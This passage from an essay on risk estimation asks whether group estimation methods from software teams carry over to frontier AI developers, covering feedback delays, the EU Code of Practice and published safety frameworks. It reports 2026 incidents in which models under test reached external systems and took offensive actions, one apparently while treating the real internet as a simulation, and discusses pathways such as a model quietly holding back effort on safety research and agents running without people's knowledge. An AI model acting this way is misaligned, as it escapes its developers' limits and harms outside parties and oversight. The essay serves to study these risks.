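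Secrecy can also keep facts from the people who need them for their estimates, including people on product teams. Weir and colleagues point out that companies share information about software vulnerabilities widely but treat the probability of a breach as commercially sensitive. At a frontier developer, the secret may be a model's ability to help make a weapon, so there are good reasons to limit who knows. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as redacted. Meta's framework allows the company to redact its reports to protect trade secrets, and commits it to explaining why, as far as it safely can.

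Outside reviewers can partly solve this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where stated in the report. The workshop participants supported sharing the general findings of risk models widely, but sharing detailed scenarios, parameters and structural components only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it, and thought that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it.

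So the conditions for pooling knowledge exist at frontier developers, probably more than at the retailer. Whether people pool what they know depends on who takes part and what they are allowed to say. The methods should transfer best to technical questions that don't affect anyone's bonus, and worst to the decision on whether to release a model.

### How soon does anyone learn whether an estimate was right?

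Programmers get better at estimating partly because they keep finding out how wrong they were. A team that estimates ten tasks every two weeks has 260 results to compare with its estimates after a year, so someone who always guesses too low will find out.

| Estimate | When the result arrives | What the estimator learns |
|---|---|---|
| "This task will take two days" | Within weeks | How far off the estimate was, many times a year |
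| "There is an 18% chance of a disclosure this year" | After a year, if somebody notices | One yes or no |
| "There is a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030" | After several years | Almost nothing if it doesn't happen; too late if it does |

Suppose the risk of a disclosure is the same each year and independent of other years. The retailer would then have a 37% chance of going five years without a disclosure if the annual risk is 18%, and a 62% chance if it is 9%. Five years without a disclosure would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.7 to 1, and the team will probably have replaced the agent by then.

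Catastrophe estimates are harder to check against outcomes. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 10%, and none happens by then, the result favours the first forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for a clearer result would defeat the purpose of risk models, which are meant to help prevent the catastrophe.

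Programmers can also make an effort estimate come true by trimming a feature to fit the estimated time. Attackers, however, change tactics when defenders respond, sometimes in the middle of an attack, so last year's result may describe a situation that no longer exists.

Both kinds of company can get faster feedback by predicting smaller events. The retailer could estimate how many replies its filter will block next month. A frontier developer could predict how much its model will help novices in an uplift study. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such studies to check parts of a risk model. They also recommend checking whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different people supply the estimates. A model that passes this check is coherent but may still be wrong.

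Even partial checks may get harder. Measuring what AI adds to an attack requires knowing how attackers do without it, and Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become difficult to identify as AI spreads into ordinary criminal work. Researchers may then have to recruit people and withhold AI from some of them.

Breach estimates differ greatly from effort estimates in the feedback that estimators get, and catastrophe estimates differ far more. The third premise holds best for the small, frequent events associated with a serious risk.

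### The 2026 test incidents as a reference group

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had reached external systems. These incidents give forecasters a first reference group for AI systems acting outside the limits their developers set. Previously, forecasters had to rely largely on laboratory experiments and argument to estimate this kind of risk.

Even without any calculation, the incidents support the conclusions that such events can happen and that they aren't limited to one company's training methods. A forecaster who put the chance of another one within a year near zero would need strong reasons.

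The disclosed incidents don't provide a rate without the number of comparable test runs. Ten incidents in 100,000 runs would be one in 10,000, while ten in 10 million would be one in a million. (All the counts here are invented.) "Four companies out of four" isn't a usable base rate either, because the companies were selected for having made a disclosure. Several incidents may also share a cause, such as one badly configured test, and should then count as little more than one.

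Any count is probably also too low. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed an attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Developers may therefore miss less conspicuous cases altogether.

The group provides even less evidence about catastrophe. Suppose ten independent incidents have occurred and none was catastrophic. If each had a 26% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5% standard, ten incidents can't rule out a risk that high, though other knowledge might. They also can't show that the risk is above zero.

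A test may also not resemble ordinary use. In the incident that worried it most, Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If that belief caused its behaviour, the incident might be weak evidence of how models behave in everyday work. Anthropic then replayed the incident with the record altered to make the real setting more obvious, and the model still took offensive actions. This weakens the reassuring explanation that the model acted as it did because it thought it was in a simulation, but the replay covered only one incident and one model.

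The retailer can learn from these cases but can't use them to estimate a probability, because its own agent answers customers and has no instructions to attack anything. Checking what the agent's software can reach is sensible whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

At least one developer has changed its estimate because of such evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Feedback should lead to revisions like this, but because both ratings are words, outsiders can't tell whether the company's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

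### Can an estimate change a decision?

For the retailer, it can. The filter that would halve the risk of a $200,000 disclosure costs $10,000 a year, so the team should buy it if the chance of a disclosure is above 10%:

> 0.10 × $200,000 × 0.5 = $10,000

The filter is worth the money at 18% but not at 4%, so the team only needs an estimate on the correct side of 10%.

Frontier developers often use a different kind of rule, the capability threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which depend on a stated likelihood or severity of harm. If a company has only a capability threshold and its model crosses it, the company has to add safeguards whether a panel puts the chance of an attack at 1% or 4%. A better estimate might still help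 the company choose between safeguards.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses both ideas. Signing it is voluntary, and it gives companies one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. These are the main requirements in its safety and security chapter for each large-scale ("systemic") risk that a company identifies:

| Measure | What a signatory must do | What it may choose |
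|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Gather information beyond tests of the model | Whether to use expert panels, incident databases or forecasts |
| 3.3 | Model the risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, starting from scenarios | Which methods |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| 4.1 | Set criteria for acceptable risk, normally tiers based on capabilities, and apply a safety margin | Whether the tiers also use risk estimates |
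| 4.2 | Proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable | How to reduce risks that aren't |

A signatory therefore has to estimate probability, but it can give the estimate in words and then base its decision on capabilities. One of the code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Readers of climate reports disagreed widely about what "unlikely" meant, and there is no reason to think regulators would agree more.

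The requirement for state-of-the-art methods does not clearly rule out a verbal matrix. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which introduces a memo written with researchers at Oxford, notes that neither the code nor the AI Act settles what makes a practice state of the art or how to judge competing claims. As long as the code lists a verbal matrix among its examples, a company that uses one can easily defend that choice.

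Two less prominent provisions could do more to improve estimates. The safety margin must account for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can calculate that accuracy only if it has recorded its past estimates in a form it can score, and a word like "unlikely" can't be scored. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Companies can check these predictions within a few years, so they could use them to find out who estimates well.

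#### What developers publish

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), most developers' safety frameworks describe structured exercises for finding extreme risks, with methods adapted from cybersecurity and national security. For cyber risks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these exercises typically start from the worst outcomes, using precedents such as the NotPetya attack. Such precedents give a group a concrete basis for estimating severity, but they are less helpful for new kinds of attack.

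Meta says that in its own exercises it first holds workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes or ways of reaching them, and then designs tests for what they find. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, an earlier version, describes the same two steps. Neither step includes private first answers, a second round or a probability. The format may vary, so Meta's staff may well do some of these things, but the published procedure covers listing threats rather than estimating them.

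The framework includes an outcome only if somebody can simulate a causal pathway to it. This makes the framework usable, but it could exclude a serious threat because nobody knows how to test for it. The rule in Elevation of Privilege that players should record only threats they can act on has the same drawback. Meta partly deals with this problem in its framework by listing outcomes for further research, and concedes that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

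Meta's ratings depend mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign them. The framework sets no probability threshold for a substantial contribution. However, a model can receive the top rating, "critical", if it introduces new catastrophic risks that Meta can neither reduce in the planned deployment nor adequately bound in likelihood or severity.

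Anthropic has published something closer to an elicitation. In a February 2026 report, it argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative.

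METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 people, where each answer is 6% of the sample. METR advised a larger sample, different framing and finer response options, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Evidence from after the model's release suggested that it couldn't do research in key fields, so the conclusion may have been right anyway. Everyone surveyed also worked for the company whose model they were judging, a problem that a larger sample of staff wouldn't fix.

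Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, breaks the risk into parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as quietly holding back effort on safety research. The report adds a term for unlisted pathways, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and another for misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. According to the post, the case for a small "other" term is unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the staff tried hard to think of everything. People who looked at pruned fault trees would have been just as confident that nothing was missing.

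The August report also writes the risks from the listed pathways as products of factors, but it rates most of these factors in words. For one kind of hidden misalignment, the chance that it exists is "very low", and the chance that the resulting harm escapes Anthropic's safeguards is "somewhat low". Suppose one reader takes these to mean 0.1% and 10%, and another takes them to mean 5% and 40%. The first gets a product of 0.01% and the second gets 2%, 200 times as high. The formula makes the argument easier to follow and criticise, but readers can't calculate the product from verbal ratings alone.

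Any such rating also assumes that the safeguards are working. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An estimate from that period that assumed the filters were working would not have applied to the company as it actually was.

METR's own conclusions are also in words rather than numbers. Its assessment of the four companies found that AI agents inside them "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start running without people's knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes percentages for AI disasters, but its panel lacks the companies' private evidence. The people with the best evidence tend not to publish numerical estimates.

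### A trial that would test transfer

A trial could test most of the argument directly. It would need several frontier developers and a larger number of product companies, with an outside evaluator in charge of the questions and answers. In outline:

1. The evaluator writes questions that will have answers within three months. A frontier developer's staff might predict how many attempts by hired testers will get past a new safeguard. The retailer's staff might predict next month's wrongly granted refunds.
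2. All teams first answer a set of questions in their usual kind of meeting. This gives each team a starting score.
3. The evaluator randomly assigns half the teams at each company to private estimates, an exchange of reasons and second private estimates. The others keep their usual meeting, extended to the same length.
4. Both groups answer the same new questions, and the evaluator scores them.

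For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 20% probability scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and someone who gave it 70% scores 0.09.

Giving both groups meetings of equal length would separate the effect of the cards from the effect of just talking about security, which the Protection Poker trials couldn't do. The starting scores and random assignment would address the weakness of the first Planning Poker study, where the team always used the cards second.

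The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose teams' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the procedure improves them by 0.02. The trial would then need about 63 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. If starting scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them would reduce this to about 32 per group, or 64 in total. Eight frontier developers could supply these if each provided eight teams, but the trial would probably need more because teams at the same company share habits and information. The product companies would need a separate sample of similar size, since the effect there might be different.

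The evaluator could test whether estimates change decisions by giving managers descriptions of mock launches. Some managers, chosen at random, would see a rating such as "low". The others would see the group's probability, the range of individual answers and the reasons given by anyone who disagreed. If both sets of managers ordered the same safeguards, better estimates would have little practical value, at least in that format.

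The trial couldn't include a catastrophe, so its questions should range from familiar to unfamiliar. Some could be about next week's tests of a model the team knows well, and others about next year's results from a model that doesn't exist yet. The Planning Poker results hint that any gain may disappear on unfamiliar tasks. If the new procedure's advantage shrinks steadily as the questions become less familiar, there is little reason to expect any of it to remain for catastrophes. If the advantage persists, using the procedure for catastrophes becomes more reasonable, though it would still mean extrapolating beyond what the trial tested.

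Companies might refuse to take part if the questions revealed weaknesses in their models, so the evaluator could publish the scores and the method but keep the questions confidential. The evaluator should also run the tests that supply the answers, because a team that has predicted few successful attacks might otherwise be tempted to hire less skilled attackers.
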